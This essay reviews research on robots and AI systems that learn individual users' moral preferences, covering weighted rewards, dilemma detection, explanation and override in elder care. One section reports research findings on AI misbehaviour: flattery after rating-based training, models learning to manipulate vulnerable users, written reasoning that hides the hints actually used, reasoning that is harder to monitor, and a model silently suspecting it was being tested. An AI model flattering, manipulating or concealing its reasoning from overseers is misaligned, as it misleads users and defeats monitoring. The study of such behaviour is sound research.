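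The advantage is that the robot can do the extensive trial and error needed to learn what each action does for health and privacy in a simulator or with other people's help. The owner supplies only the weights, much as users of personalised reward models do for chatbots. Deschamps and colleagues review some methods that learn a good policy for every possible set of weights in advance, so a person could change her weights without retraining the robot.

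The effect of a weight depends on the scale used for the scores. If the designers had scored health from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the health scores would be 1.8 and 0.8, and the choice would switch from the private record to the daily report at a health weight of 0.375. A woman who set her health weight to 0.5 would get the private record on the first scale and the daily report on the second. She could hardly be expected to know this when she moved the slider.

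*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) addressed an early version of this problem. To represent a program's uncertainty between moral theories, such as utilitarianism, which counts all harm, and a deontological theory that counts only harm the program itself causes, designers gave each theory a credence, or degree of belief. Adding up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, would give more influence to whichever theory used bigger numbers, so Ecoffet and Lehman used a vote among the theories instead.

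Under Nash voting, each theory had an equal budget of votes, weighted by its credence. When a simple trolley problem was the only decision, the theory with more credence determined the outcome, however many people were in danger. Variance voting rescaled each theory's scores to have the same spread. It could find compromises, such as diverting the trolley towards two people when one theory favoured pushing a man in front of it and the other favoured doing nothing.

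Variance voting also had a flaw. Adding a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose could change which of the other actions won, because it widened the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the differences among the other actions counted for less. The experiments used tiny grid worlds, and the credences were the designers' rather than the users'. But however the weights are chosen, somebody still has to decide how much health is worth a given amount of privacy.

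A weighted sum also excludes some reasonable moral views. Suppose a third option, C, sends the daughter a weekly summary and scores 0.6 for health and 0.5 for privacy. Neither A nor B beats it on both values. A woman who thinks neither value should fall below 0.5 would choose C, the only option that meets her standard. But A or B has a higher total than C whatever the weights. At a health weight of 0.55, for example, C scores about 0.56 and the others about 0.58.

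### A system that asks about dilemmas

*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) describes a system that lets people set standards of this kind instead of weights. The system was built for a simulated smart grid, in which buildings share locally produced electricity. Each program manages one building's energy, deciding for instance how much to take from the building's battery, the shared supply or the national grid. It receives separate rewards for the inhabitants' well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability.

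The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* explains why the rewards stay separate. An action that scores 0.5 on each of two values has the same average as one that satisfies the first completely and the second not at all. A program given only the average might pick between them at random, and nobody would know there had been a moral choice to make.

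The system works in four steps:

1. **Learning what actions do.** In a training phase without users, the program tries out actions and learns a Q estimate for each value. One version of the program weights all four values equally while exploring, and four others concentrate on one value each. These weights only guide the search for useful actions and never decide what to do for a user.
2. **Finding dilemmas.** The user sets minimum levels for the values, as percentages of the best possible result. She might accept at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology with only 50% on well-being. If some action meets her standard, the program carries one out without asking. If none does, the situation counts as a dilemma.
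3. **Asking the user.** The program removes actions that another action beats or equals on every value, and near-duplicates of those that remain. The user picks one from the shortened list. She also defines a context by setting upper and lower limits for the features of the situation, such as the time of day.
4. **Reusing the answer.** Whenever a later dilemma falls within those limits, the program repeats her choice.

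This is quite different from learning by approval, because the trial and error happens before the user is involved, and one answer from her can then apply to hundreds of cases. She also decides which situations are alike. Her preferences can change with the context, so she might prioritize cost during the day and comfort at night.

Chaput and colleagues tested the system over 10,000 time steps, counting the dilemmas that matched no existing context. The number dropped sharply during the first 50 steps, and the user had to define only 42 contexts in the whole run. Filtering cut the choice in each dilemma from 45 actions to an average of about four. According to the thesis chapter, every step counted as a dilemma, possibly because the minimum levels were too high, so a less demanding user would have faced fewer questions.

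However, the only user was one of the researchers. According to the chapter, there was not enough time or resources for a panel of ordinary users, who would "most certainly" have found the interface "confusing". The measure of success is also incomplete, because it counts interruptions but not whether the stored choices were right. A user who defined one context broadly enough to cover everything would be asked only once, but the program would then repeat her choice in situations where she might have wanted something else.

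Users can also choose only among actions the program has found. In a separate test, 20 randomly weighted policies all scored only around 0.2 out of 1 for environmental sustainability, so a committed environmentalist would have had little to choose from, however clearly she stated her view.

### Learning a value system from behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues return to weights but try to learn them from a person's behaviour. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, which they call its grounding. Experts compare pairs of trajectories and rate how much better one is than the other for a value such as sustainability, and a neural network learns a reward function from their answers. The program then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain one person's behaviour.

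This division of labour is sensible because experts provide the comparisons, which require most of the data. The researchers prove that in the best case, where a value depends on a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough. In practice they used thousands. The method assumes that people largely agree on what the values mean and differ only in how much they care about each. That may be roughly true of fuel consumption, but it is less obviously true of privacy, since one woman may think a report to her daughter violates her privacy and another may not.

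The researchers tested the method in two simulated settings. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has to balance professionalism, such as waiting for the right equipment, against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. The network learned from 10,000 pairs of trajectories. The program then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories.

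The second setting was a road network based on part of Shanghai, with 714 road segments. Simulated drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the program learned to choose the same routes as they did. It also predicted at least 95% of their preferences between random trajectories. But it sometimes got their reasons wrong:

| Weights | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
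| One driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the program learned | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver did not care about sustainability, but the program gave it some weight in the driver's preferences. On these roads, faster routes tend to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver worried about the climate often make the same choices. People's reasons were hard to infer from their thermostat settings for the same reason. The error does little harm while the roads stay as they are. If a new motorway made the fastest route the most polluting one, the learned weights could lead the program to choose a slower, cleaner route than this driver wants.

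These results show that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but not that it works for people. The simulated agents were designed to follow weighted sums, and the program received their complete policies rather than a sample of their journeys. A real person would supply a limited and inconsistent record, and the researchers say they have not yet tested the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

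A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), describes a program that asks people for comparisons while it is learning and groups those with similar weights into clusters, each with its own policy. Members of a cluster can share data, but a person with unusual values gets the nearest cluster's weights even if they fit her poorly. The researchers measure how well each person's cluster represents her preferences and try to balance that against having few, clearly different clusters. The EXOSOUL project's attempt to sort people into two types failed because the types predicted behaviour poorly, so the success of clustering depends heavily on how many clusters there are and how closely real people fit them.

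### Why approval is a poor stand-in

Comparisons and minimum levels both require some effort from the user. A smile, a thank-you or a click on a thumbs-up button is much easier to collect and use as the reward, but even sincere approval can differ from the person's moral preferences.

The patient who knows that she gets stubborn when she is ill, and wants her robot to keep reminding her to take her pill, will probably scold it when it does. A robot that learned from her reactions would soon stop mentioning the pill. She reacts to a reminder immediately, whereas the effects of missed doses appear weeks later and may never affect her ratings. She can also react only to what she notices, so the robot could avoid her annoyance altogether by no longer telling her about missed pills.

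Language models provide evidence of this problem in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. It had made several other changes at the same time, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

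In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the kind of human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and they sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally.

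The last result is especially troubling for personalisation. A system that adapts to one person's ratings can easily learn which comforting untruths please her. If she asks whether she was unfair to her sister, "no" will probably get a better rating than "perhaps", and the system will treat her pleasure as a considered moral view.

A system could reduce the problem by asking her later, when she is calm, what the robot should have done, and by recording that answer separately from whether she was pleased. The system would then be asking for her moral judgment directly, though she might still defend a choice because it suited her.

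### When the behaviour counts as moral

There is also a philosophical reason to keep those two answers apart. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when we can call a reward-driven program's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral standards share with other standards, such as those of self-interest.

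A reward function, together with the aim of maximising it, supplies a standard by which an action can be good or bad and a policy can be right or wrong. In textbook reinforcement learning, this standard works like the learner's self-interest. Morality is a separate standard that can conflict with self-interest, so Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a program needs a distinct moral reward function before moral terms apply to what it does.

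They use this test to criticise an earlier system that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The system inferred its rewards from demonstrations, and those rewards mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts. In their view, this leaves no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral, even when it spares every ghost. The criticism seems harsh here, since most people would care more about whether the program spares the ghosts than about how it stores its rewards, but it applies well to approval. A thumbs-up can express pleasure, convenience or moral agreement, and nobody can separate these once a system has turned it into a single number.

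Systems with one reward per value do better on this test, because several numbers can represent several moral considerations. Knoks and Slavkovik still object when such a system ranks its values in a fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation keeping a promise might matter more than somebody's welfare. The contexts in the smart-grid system allow for such reversals if the user defines them narrowly enough.

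A program can pass the test and still have bad morals. In a deliberately absurd example from 2016, a program is not told whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, so it asks. If the answer is killing, it receives a reward of 3 for killing three people. Because the example has a distinct ethical reward function, moral terms apply, and killing counts as right by that standard. A reward function learned faithfully from a bigot would also pass, so a personalised system would still need limits that do not come from the user's preferences.

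Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that a program trained on human feedback can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward. If a friend serves a vegan lunch and says "I thought it was the right thing to do", we may readily accept that, but they doubt that we would accept the same answer from a machine.

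## Explanations, reasons and the user's power to correct

If a resident discovers that her robot kept quiet about a missed pill and asks it why, the answer "Silence had the highest expected reward" could be true but useless to her.

She may want an explanation, meaning an account of what caused the output. Perhaps the robot detected a second voice in the room, which lowered its estimate for speaking. She may instead want a justification, meaning reasons that would make the silence right, for example that she hates reminders in front of visitors and this pill can safely wait an hour. Or she may only want a prediction of whether the robot will speak up tomorrow when she is alone.

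Explanation, predictability and justification can each exist without the others. An engineer could fully explain a robot's silence by tracing the arithmetic through every weight in its network, without learning whether the silence was right. A pillbox that beeps every hour until somebody opens it is entirely predictable but cannot give reasons. A robot could produce an excellent justification for a silence that really came from a broken loudspeaker.

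### What the critics find missing

Misselhorn argues that purely bottom-up systems in care lack explanations, reasons and any power for the user to correct them. Because nobody can see what such a system has learned, it is hard to tell when it is capable of moral learning or how it will develop. Its behaviour is also hard to predict and explain, which may put users at risk. She thinks the moral basis of a system's decisions must be transparent even if it always behaves well.

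Testing can reduce the first two problems without anybody understanding the network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out its mechanism, because long experience had shown what it did. But aspirin stays the same, and millions of people take it. A personalised robot has one user and keeps learning from her, so the results of a test in March may not apply in June. Testing doesn't help with the demand for a moral basis, because a record of good behaviour doesn't include the reasons for it.

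van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, go further and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They notice that supporters of such machines make two claims that fit badly together. One is that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to predict, so they need moral competence of their own. The other is that moral competence will lead the public to trust them. It is inconsistent, they argue, to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trusted.

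They also ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm would require letting others examine how it works, what its developers decided and what the alternatives were. Trusting its designers would require a code of conduct, and trusting the development process would require standards and certificates, like the labels on fair-trade coffee.

People are unpredictable too, and we trust many of them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that society restrains dangerous people, for example by imprisoning them, and that most of us assume a stranger won't hurt us on purpose. This seems right, but it weakens their argument, because it means that trust requires predictability only about the things that matter most. A resident could trust a robot without knowing when it will next remind her to drink, if she was sure it would never film her in the bath.

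Their other doubt concerns machines that supposedly reason about morality better than we do. If a machine found moral truths that everyone else had missed, people would have to take its superiority on faith, because they would have no independent standard to check it against. This worry is less serious for a personalised system, which is meant to follow its user's view, not improve on it. The user can judge whether the robot got a decision right because her own view is the standard, at least within the limits of law and shared norms. But she can judge only the decisions she notices, and a decision she agrees with may still rest on a reason she would reject.

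*Ethical content in artificial intelligence systems* (Bertoncini and Serafim, 2023) describes explanation as a moral right of the people a system affects, and holds that autonomous decisions must rest on coherent reasons. These are separate demands, because a loan applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score has an explanation but has not been told why a postcode should count.

### Two refusals and a silent camera

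Vera and Joan each live alone, and each has refused a safety monitor with a camera and a humming fan several times. Vera refused because she thinks nobody should be watched in her own home, and Joan because the hum keeps her awake. The robot recorded only that both women refused.

The logistic formula from the kidney experiments shows what goes wrong next. Suppose both women give the added safety a value of 1, and the score for accepting a device is:

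score = 1 − pC − nH

Here C is 1 if the device has a camera, and H is 1 if it hums. The weight p is how much a woman minds the camera, and n is how much she minds the hum. Vera has p = 2 and n = 0, and Joan has p = 0 and n = 2. The table gives each woman's probability of accepting each of three devices, and the prediction of a model trained only on their answers about the humming camera.

| Device | Vera | Joan | Model's prediction for both |
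|---|---|---|---|
| Humming camera | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Silent camera | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Humming floor sensor, no camera | 73% | 27% | 50% |

Even if the model has the correct value for safety, it can infer from the refusals only that p and n add up to 2. If its designers penalise large weights, as is usual with little data, it assigns 1 to each. A thousand more refusals of humming cameras would make the total more precise but would not help the model divide it between p and n. So when a silent camera comes on the market, the model has to treat the two women alike. If the robot installs the camera for both, it films Vera against her will, and if it does nothing, Joan goes without a monitor she would probably have liked.

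Filming Vera is the worse of these errors, because her refusal expresses a moral preference, whereas Joan's expresses a taste. Joan can also still ask for a camera later, but nobody can undo a week of filming. A robot that cannot tell the two refusals apart should therefore offer the camera rather than install it.

More varied choices would also solve the problem. Offering the humming floor sensor would help to distinguish the women, since Vera would probably take it and Joan probably would not. But such comparisons are rare in everyday life because the relevant features tend to occur together, as speed and fuel economy did on the simulated roads of Shanghai. Observing Vera at home to learn her values might also violate them, a danger Misselhorn raises about inferring values from behaviour in general.

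It would be quicker to ask her why. "I don't want to be watched" answers the question about the silent camera and is also relevant to a microphone, a location tracker and a daily report to her daughter. The EXOSOUL questionnaire already collects some information of this kind, and people's explanations helped GPT-4o learn when to make exceptions.

A system that only has to learn a shared norm does not need Vera's reason. Among thousands of people, some will have considered silent cameras and others humming sensors, so their pooled choices separate the objection to cameras from the objection to noise. They might show that 70% of those who refuse a humming camera do so for privacy. That describes the population well, but a robot that relied on it would keep treating Joan as privacy-minded even if she objected only to the hum.

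People have also long debated shared norms in public, such as those about surveillance, so a critic can dispute a model's general verdict on surveillance without knowing how the model reached it. But only Vera can confirm that the robot has understood her, and she can't do so unless it tells her what reasons it has attributed to her.

### Extracting readable rules

Some researchers try to supply the missing reasons by translating a trained network into rules. They often use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives readable logical rules from background knowledge and a few examples.

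*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to explain neural networks trained on individual people's preferences, though these preferences concerned food and not morality. Each user compared 210 pairs of recipes from an Italian cookery website. The researchers trained a separate network for each user, and these networks correctly predicted about 83% of the answers they had not seen. The researchers then had each network compare new pairs of recipes and used a program called ILASP to find a short list of rules that would give the same results. In one list, vegetables, meat and difficulty counted in a recipe's favour, while stewing and being a dairy-based first course counted against it.

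Anybody can read such a list, which had one to five rules on average. But the rules matched the network's choices only about 65% to 74% of the time, even though the researchers chose the ten users whose networks were most accurate.

The users had also rated how much they liked each ingredient and cooking method, so the researchers could replace the weights in the rules with ones based on those ratings. The two versions of the rules agreed on about 50% to 71% of comparisons. A network can apparently predict a person's choices well while the reasons extracted from it often conflict with what she says she likes. The network, the extraction or the ratings might be at fault, and any of these would be a problem for a moral decision.

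The researchers also sought to explain single choices by extracting rules from small variations on one pair of recipes. The rules matched the network better as the variations became smaller. In 5% to 10% of cases, however, the program returned no rules, mainly where the network had marked nearly all the variations as uncertain. Users would probably especially want an explanation in such cases.

A simpler approach may be to skip the network and derive rules directly from users' answers. For the ten users, such rules predicted 77.5% of their other answers. Bertoncini and Serafim report that better-performing machine-learning systems tend to be less explainable, and these rules were indeed less accurate than the networks. The networks' 83% is an average over all users, so the gap for these ten was probably larger than five or six points. Computing the rules also took about 43 hours, though a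 faster version took under a minute and reached 72%. Still, some people might accept a few more mistakes from a robot whose rules they could read and correct.

Rules extracted from reinforcement learning fit even less well. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, trained two simulated robots to deliver shelves in a warehouse and derived rules from their behaviour. The ten rules for one robot look sensible. For example, it should move forward when it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is just to the north. But the rules called for the action a robot actually took only about 8% of the time early in training, rising to a peak of almost 30%. The figure was generally lower in larger or harder warehouses.

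The rules for picking up and putting down a shelf did much better than those for moving around, probably because a robot can reach the same place by many routes. A care robot's decision to ring a relative may be more like picking up a shelf, so the overall figure could understate how well rules would do for such decisions. However, a reader who saw only the ten rules would not know how much they left out.

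Veronese and colleagues also found that the extracted rules kept changing after the robots' scores levelled off. Some of this change may be noise in the extraction, but it gives some support to Misselhorn's worry about how learning systems develop, since a robot could change how it earns its ratings while the ratings stay the same.

### Whether language models' stated reasons are the real ones

Learned systems can give explanations if they are language models. A chatbot will readily explain any verdict, in good prose and at whatever length the user likes, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when its reasons did produce the answer.

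In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged two language models towards particular answers. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote out reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers given after such nudges, and only one mentioned the nudge.

Models that reason at length before answering did better, but they still usually left out the hints they had used. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions mostly had factual answers. Moral explanations might be more faithful, but probably not by much, since models learn from text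 in which people often present their own conduct in a good light.

A model's written reasoning can affect its verdict, though it may leave out other influences. In the experiment on Reddit quarrels, requiring models to explain themselves first changed many of their verdicts.

Newer models may be leaving more of their reasoning out of what they write. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

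The alternative is to study the model's inner workings. Lindsey's post of 3 December 2026 explains how the Anthropic team that does this has changed its priorities. For years its main aim was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

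These teams are still working on explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of the more promising tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured something about the original. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

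A tool like this could in principle check whether a robot that claims to have considered Vera's privacy really did. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful or clear descriptions. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because models may write down less and less of their reasoning.

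Models may also be able to introspect on their internal states, according to evidence in an October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. When the researchers planted a concept in the activity of Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, it detected the concept only about 20% of the time. A user who asks such a model for its reasons may therefore get a true report, but she can't easily tell when she has.

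The fifth premise of the argument against learning was that these systems give no reasons the person could check. They now give plenty of reasons, but an ordinary user at home is still largely unable to check them.

### People misreport their reasons too

It may seem unfair to demand that a machine explain its reasons when people can't reliably explain their own. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

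In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people fill in a survey of their moral opinions on a form that secretly reversed two of the statements after they had answered. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

The usual reply is that we can ask a person again and hold her to her answer. If a carer says she kept a secret to respect a patient's privacy and then gossips about him at lunch, he can confront her with what she said. She may be embarrassed, apologise or lose her job. A chatbot has no reputation of its own, and unless somebody stores the conversation, it may have no record of the reason it gave yesterday.

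Hall's experiment shows that this reply needs qualifying. The people who defended a view they had never expressed were, in a sense, being held to an answer, but this brought nobody closer to the truth about their original judgment. Asking again is valuable instead because once someone has given a reason in public, others can expect her to act on it. The reason then helps to predict and regulate what she does next, even if it was a poor account of what she did before.

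Designers could give machines a version of this. Suppose the robot tells the resident that it kept quiet because she had a visitor. That implies it would have spoken if she had been alone, which she can check the next evening. If the designers also have the robot store the reason as a rule and follow it, the reason becomes a reliable guide to its behavior from then on, whatever caused the original silence. This requires a part of the system that the stored rule can control, but not a way to interpret neural networks.

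The same point applies to the user's own reasons. Vera may say she objects to being watched when she is really bothered by looking frail. A robot that had to predict her behaviour should look for the hidden cause, but one that follows her moral preferences should give more weight to the reason she stands by after thinking about it, even if that reason doesn't fully explain her objection.

### Is a power to override enough?

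Misselhorn accepts that a system which adapts to its user's values can get them wrong, and that the user may not be able to see how it works. The user must therefore be able to correct or override its decisions at any time. She also wants the system to monitor itself, report regularly on whether it is working properly, and switch itself off if it becomes unsafe.

For many decisions, the power to override is a good substitute for an explanation. If the robot turns the lights down too early, the resident can turn them up again without needing to know what caused the mistake. Overriding works when she notices the decision, can reverse it and is the main person it affects.

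The user's power to correct the robot works less well for the decisions a moral avatar is supposed to make. A user who is about to forget her medicine is unlikely to override the robot's decision, because she doesn't know there is anything to override. Even a user with a clear mind will sometimes be asleep, distracted or on the floor after a fall. A machine that only waited for instructions would avoid this problem, but it would never remind anyone of anything.

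van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer to leave the moral decision with a human being. They describe Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, while the operator decides what to do. That is a sensible arrangement in a call centre. In a private home at night there may be no operator, and the person who would have to decide may be the one having the heart attack.

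An unrestricted override can even defeat the user's own considered view. The patient who knows that she gets stubborn when she is ill has asked her robot to persist, but when she is ill she will tell it to stop. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a similar case, in which an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine and it is unclear whether a good robot would fetch it. Giving reasons can help. If the robot reminds the patient that she asked it on Monday to keep pressing her, and why, she can still refuse, but she will know what she is overriding.

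She should not be able to override some decisions alone, because they affect other people or fall under limits that the designers have fixed. She then needs a way to appeal to somebody with the authority to change them. Suppose the robot keeps calling an ambulance because it has detected no movement for three hours, when she has been in the garden. To show that it is making a mistake, rather than just assert it, she or her daughter has to find out that it relied on a motion sensor in the living room.

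Even after a successful override, the robot still doesn't know why the user objected. If it installs the silent camera and Vera switches it off, the robot only records another refusal. Unless it asks her why, it might next offer her a microphone, which she could refuse for the same reason.

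## Systems that combine fixed values with learned weights

If Vera's robot had a built-in list of values that included privacy, it could treat her refusal of the camera as evidence of how much she values privacy, and so have reason not to offer her a microphone. Most hybrid designs work this way, starting with a fixed list of values and learning only how a particular person weighs them.

In principle, combining fixed values with learned weights answers three of the critics' premises. Learning a handful of weights should take less data than training a whole network. A situation that occurs only once can still involve familiar values, such as health and privacy. A system that decides by named values can also report which of them determined its decision. Existing designs vary considerably in how far they achieve this, and researchers have mostly tested them on invented users.

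### A rule learned from experts

Anderson, Anderson and Armen built MedEthEx, the adviser for health workers, around one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each case, such as that of the patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, consists of the two actions' scores on the duties of respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

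The program learns from the differences between the two actions. For the religious patient, persuading is 3 points worse than accepting on autonomy, but 2 points better on both avoiding harm and doing good. Each expert verdict provides two examples, a set of differences that makes one action preferable and the same set with the signs reversed, which does not. Inductive logic programming looks for a rule that fits all the examples. It starts with a rule so general that any action is preferable to any other, and adds conditions, such as a minimum difference in harm, until the rule covers no wrong answers. If the rule then misses some right answers, the program adds another set of conditions as an alternative.

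The program learned from four cases the rule that a carer should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause her some harm or lose her a great benefit. In Misselhorn's wording, the first condition is that overriding the patient should violate her autonomy only slightly. Accepting the religious patient's refusal scores +2 for autonomy, so the refusal counts as fully autonomous and the carer should accept it.

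*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) points out that inductive logic programming does not need the huge numbers of examples that other kinds of machine learning do. But four examples were enough here largely because people had already reduced each patient's case to a few numbers, with only 18 possible combinations.

The Andersons later built EthEl, which reminds elderly people to take their medicine. A doctor or nurse enters the time a dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could do, how soon that harm would appear, and the greatest benefit of taking it. As time passes, EthEl recalculates how much each duty is at stake, and it issues a reminder or notifies somebody when doing so becomes the better action. A simpler device might call the doctor after three refusals, whatever the medicine was for. The Andersons also ran the procedure on a Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall robot that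 can bring patients their medicine.

In a later version, the program learns both the duties and the rule for weighing them from discussing cases with an ethics expert. Under the learned rule, one action is preferable to another if it is at least 1 point better on avoiding harm or at least 3 points better on doing good. Otherwise, it can still be preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on avoiding harm, 3 points worse on doing good and 1 point worse on autonomy. So the robot reports a missed dose if missing it would do any harm, but respects the patient's decision if she would only lose a small benefit.

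The two rules disagree about the religious patient. Persuading her is 2 points better on avoiding harm, so the later rule favours persuasion. Both rules came from expert verdicts about patients who would not take their medicine, though it may still be unfair to apply a rule learned for reminders to a religious refusal. The result depends heavily on which cases the experts happened to teach from.

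Neither rule can adapt to individuals, because two patients with the same scores always get the same answer, even if they feel differently about being persuaded. Misselhorn argues that the Andersons' method leaves no room for such differences, because they want the principles to rest on a consensus of experts. She also finds the three duties too coarse. They do not separate physical health from psychological well-being, and it is unclear whether dignity, privacy or the enjoyment of company fits under any of them.

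The experts' role, more than the algorithm, seems to be the main obstacle to personalisation. A patient could judge all 18 cases in an afternoon, and the same program could then produce her own rule, which she could read and dispute. The Andersons' approach therefore needs few examples and produces rules that people can understand. It handles one-off situations less well, because somebody must score each new case, and a consideration such as embarrassment in front of a visitor counts only if it affects one of the three duties.

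### A moral avatar

Misselhorn's moral avatar would leave the weighing to its user. Its fixed values come from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people need in order to flourish. The list includes life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. In the 2019 paper, Misselhorn sets out four steps for turning this list into a robot's software:

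1. Researchers interview old people about which values matter to them in care, and discuss the answers with ethicists in focus groups.
2. They write scenarios from daily care in which these values conflict. One asks whether the robot should constantly monitor a person's medical condition and report it to a hospital.
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form that the robot can process.
4. The user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the robot infers her value profile. It applies the profile to new cases and revises it whenever she rates or overrides a decision.

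If a user ranked autonomy high and worried little about her health, the robot would intervene less obtrusively. A user who cared a lot about privacy might not connect the robot to the internet.

Ranking a few values takes little data. If a person answers consistently, seven questions that each compare two values are always enough to rank five values. But a ranking leaves many decisions open. A woman who ranks autonomy above health may still want the robot to disturb her if she has been lying on the bathroom floor for an hour. The robot has to learn how much danger justifies how much intrusion, and Misselhorn does not specify a method for this. A hierarchical model could provide one by using other users' answers where the person's own are missing.

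The avatar could handle a new situation, provided it recognised which values were in conflict. For example, if the daughter rings while her mother is in the bath, the robot has to work out that answering with the camera on involves her mother's privacy. This ability has to come from the third step, which Misselhorn describes in two sentences.

In 2019 Misselhorn wrote that nobody had yet implemented the approach. The 2024 paper develops the philosophical case but reports no prototype or trial. The avatar is a plausible answer to the argument against learning, but there is no evidence yet of how many scenarios it would need or whether users would recognise themselves in their profiles.

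### Dispositions and the consistency test

The EXOSOUL project starts from a person's choices instead of a list of values. Alfieri and colleagues report that 122 people began their questionnaire and 88 finished it, taking 26 minutes on average. Those who finished each made a choice in 13 scenarios and gave 52 ratings of their reasons. That is a modest demand on a user, although more than a quarter of the people who started did not finish.

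One of the four ratings, for the influence of personal experience, barely differed between people who would not tell an acquaintance about a damaging lie (4.4 on average) and those who would (4.2). Alfieri and colleagues proposed replacing it with two ratings, one for how gratifying the choice is and one for the social image it creates.

In the 2026 paper, Donati and colleagues keep four ratings and arrange them in a grid. Two concern consequences, for others and for oneself. The other two concern rules, which may be social norms or principles drawn from personal experience. They then represent each answer as a moral disposition, a tendency that shows itself in certain conditions. In the model, a disposition links a situation and the available actions to the action the person would choose.

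The questionnaire's designers encode each scenario by hand. They describe the park with the ripe fruit by five true-or-false features: the property is private, nobody is watching, there is a gate, the gate is open, and there is something desirable inside. They also score each action on the same four scales the user rates. Taking a fruit gets 1 for consequences for others, 4 for consequences for oneself, 1 for social norms and 3 for personal experience.

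Before storing an answer, the program checks whether the user's ratings of her reasons resemble the designers' scores for the action she chose. A user who would take a fruit might, for example, rate her reasons 1, 5, 1 and 5. The program compares her rating with the designers' score on each scale, adds up the smaller numbers, and divides that total by the sum of the larger ones.

| | Others | Self | Norms | Experience | Total |
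|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' scores for taking a fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |
| User's reasons | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | |
| Smaller number | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Larger number | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The result is 9/12, or 0.75. The threshold in this example is 0.7, so the answer counts as consistent and the program stores the disposition. If the result had been below the threshold, the program would have learned nothing from her answer. In the 2024 version of the model, Donati and colleagues assumed an "oracle" that could tell whether an answer made sense, so a test that anyone can calculate is an improvement.

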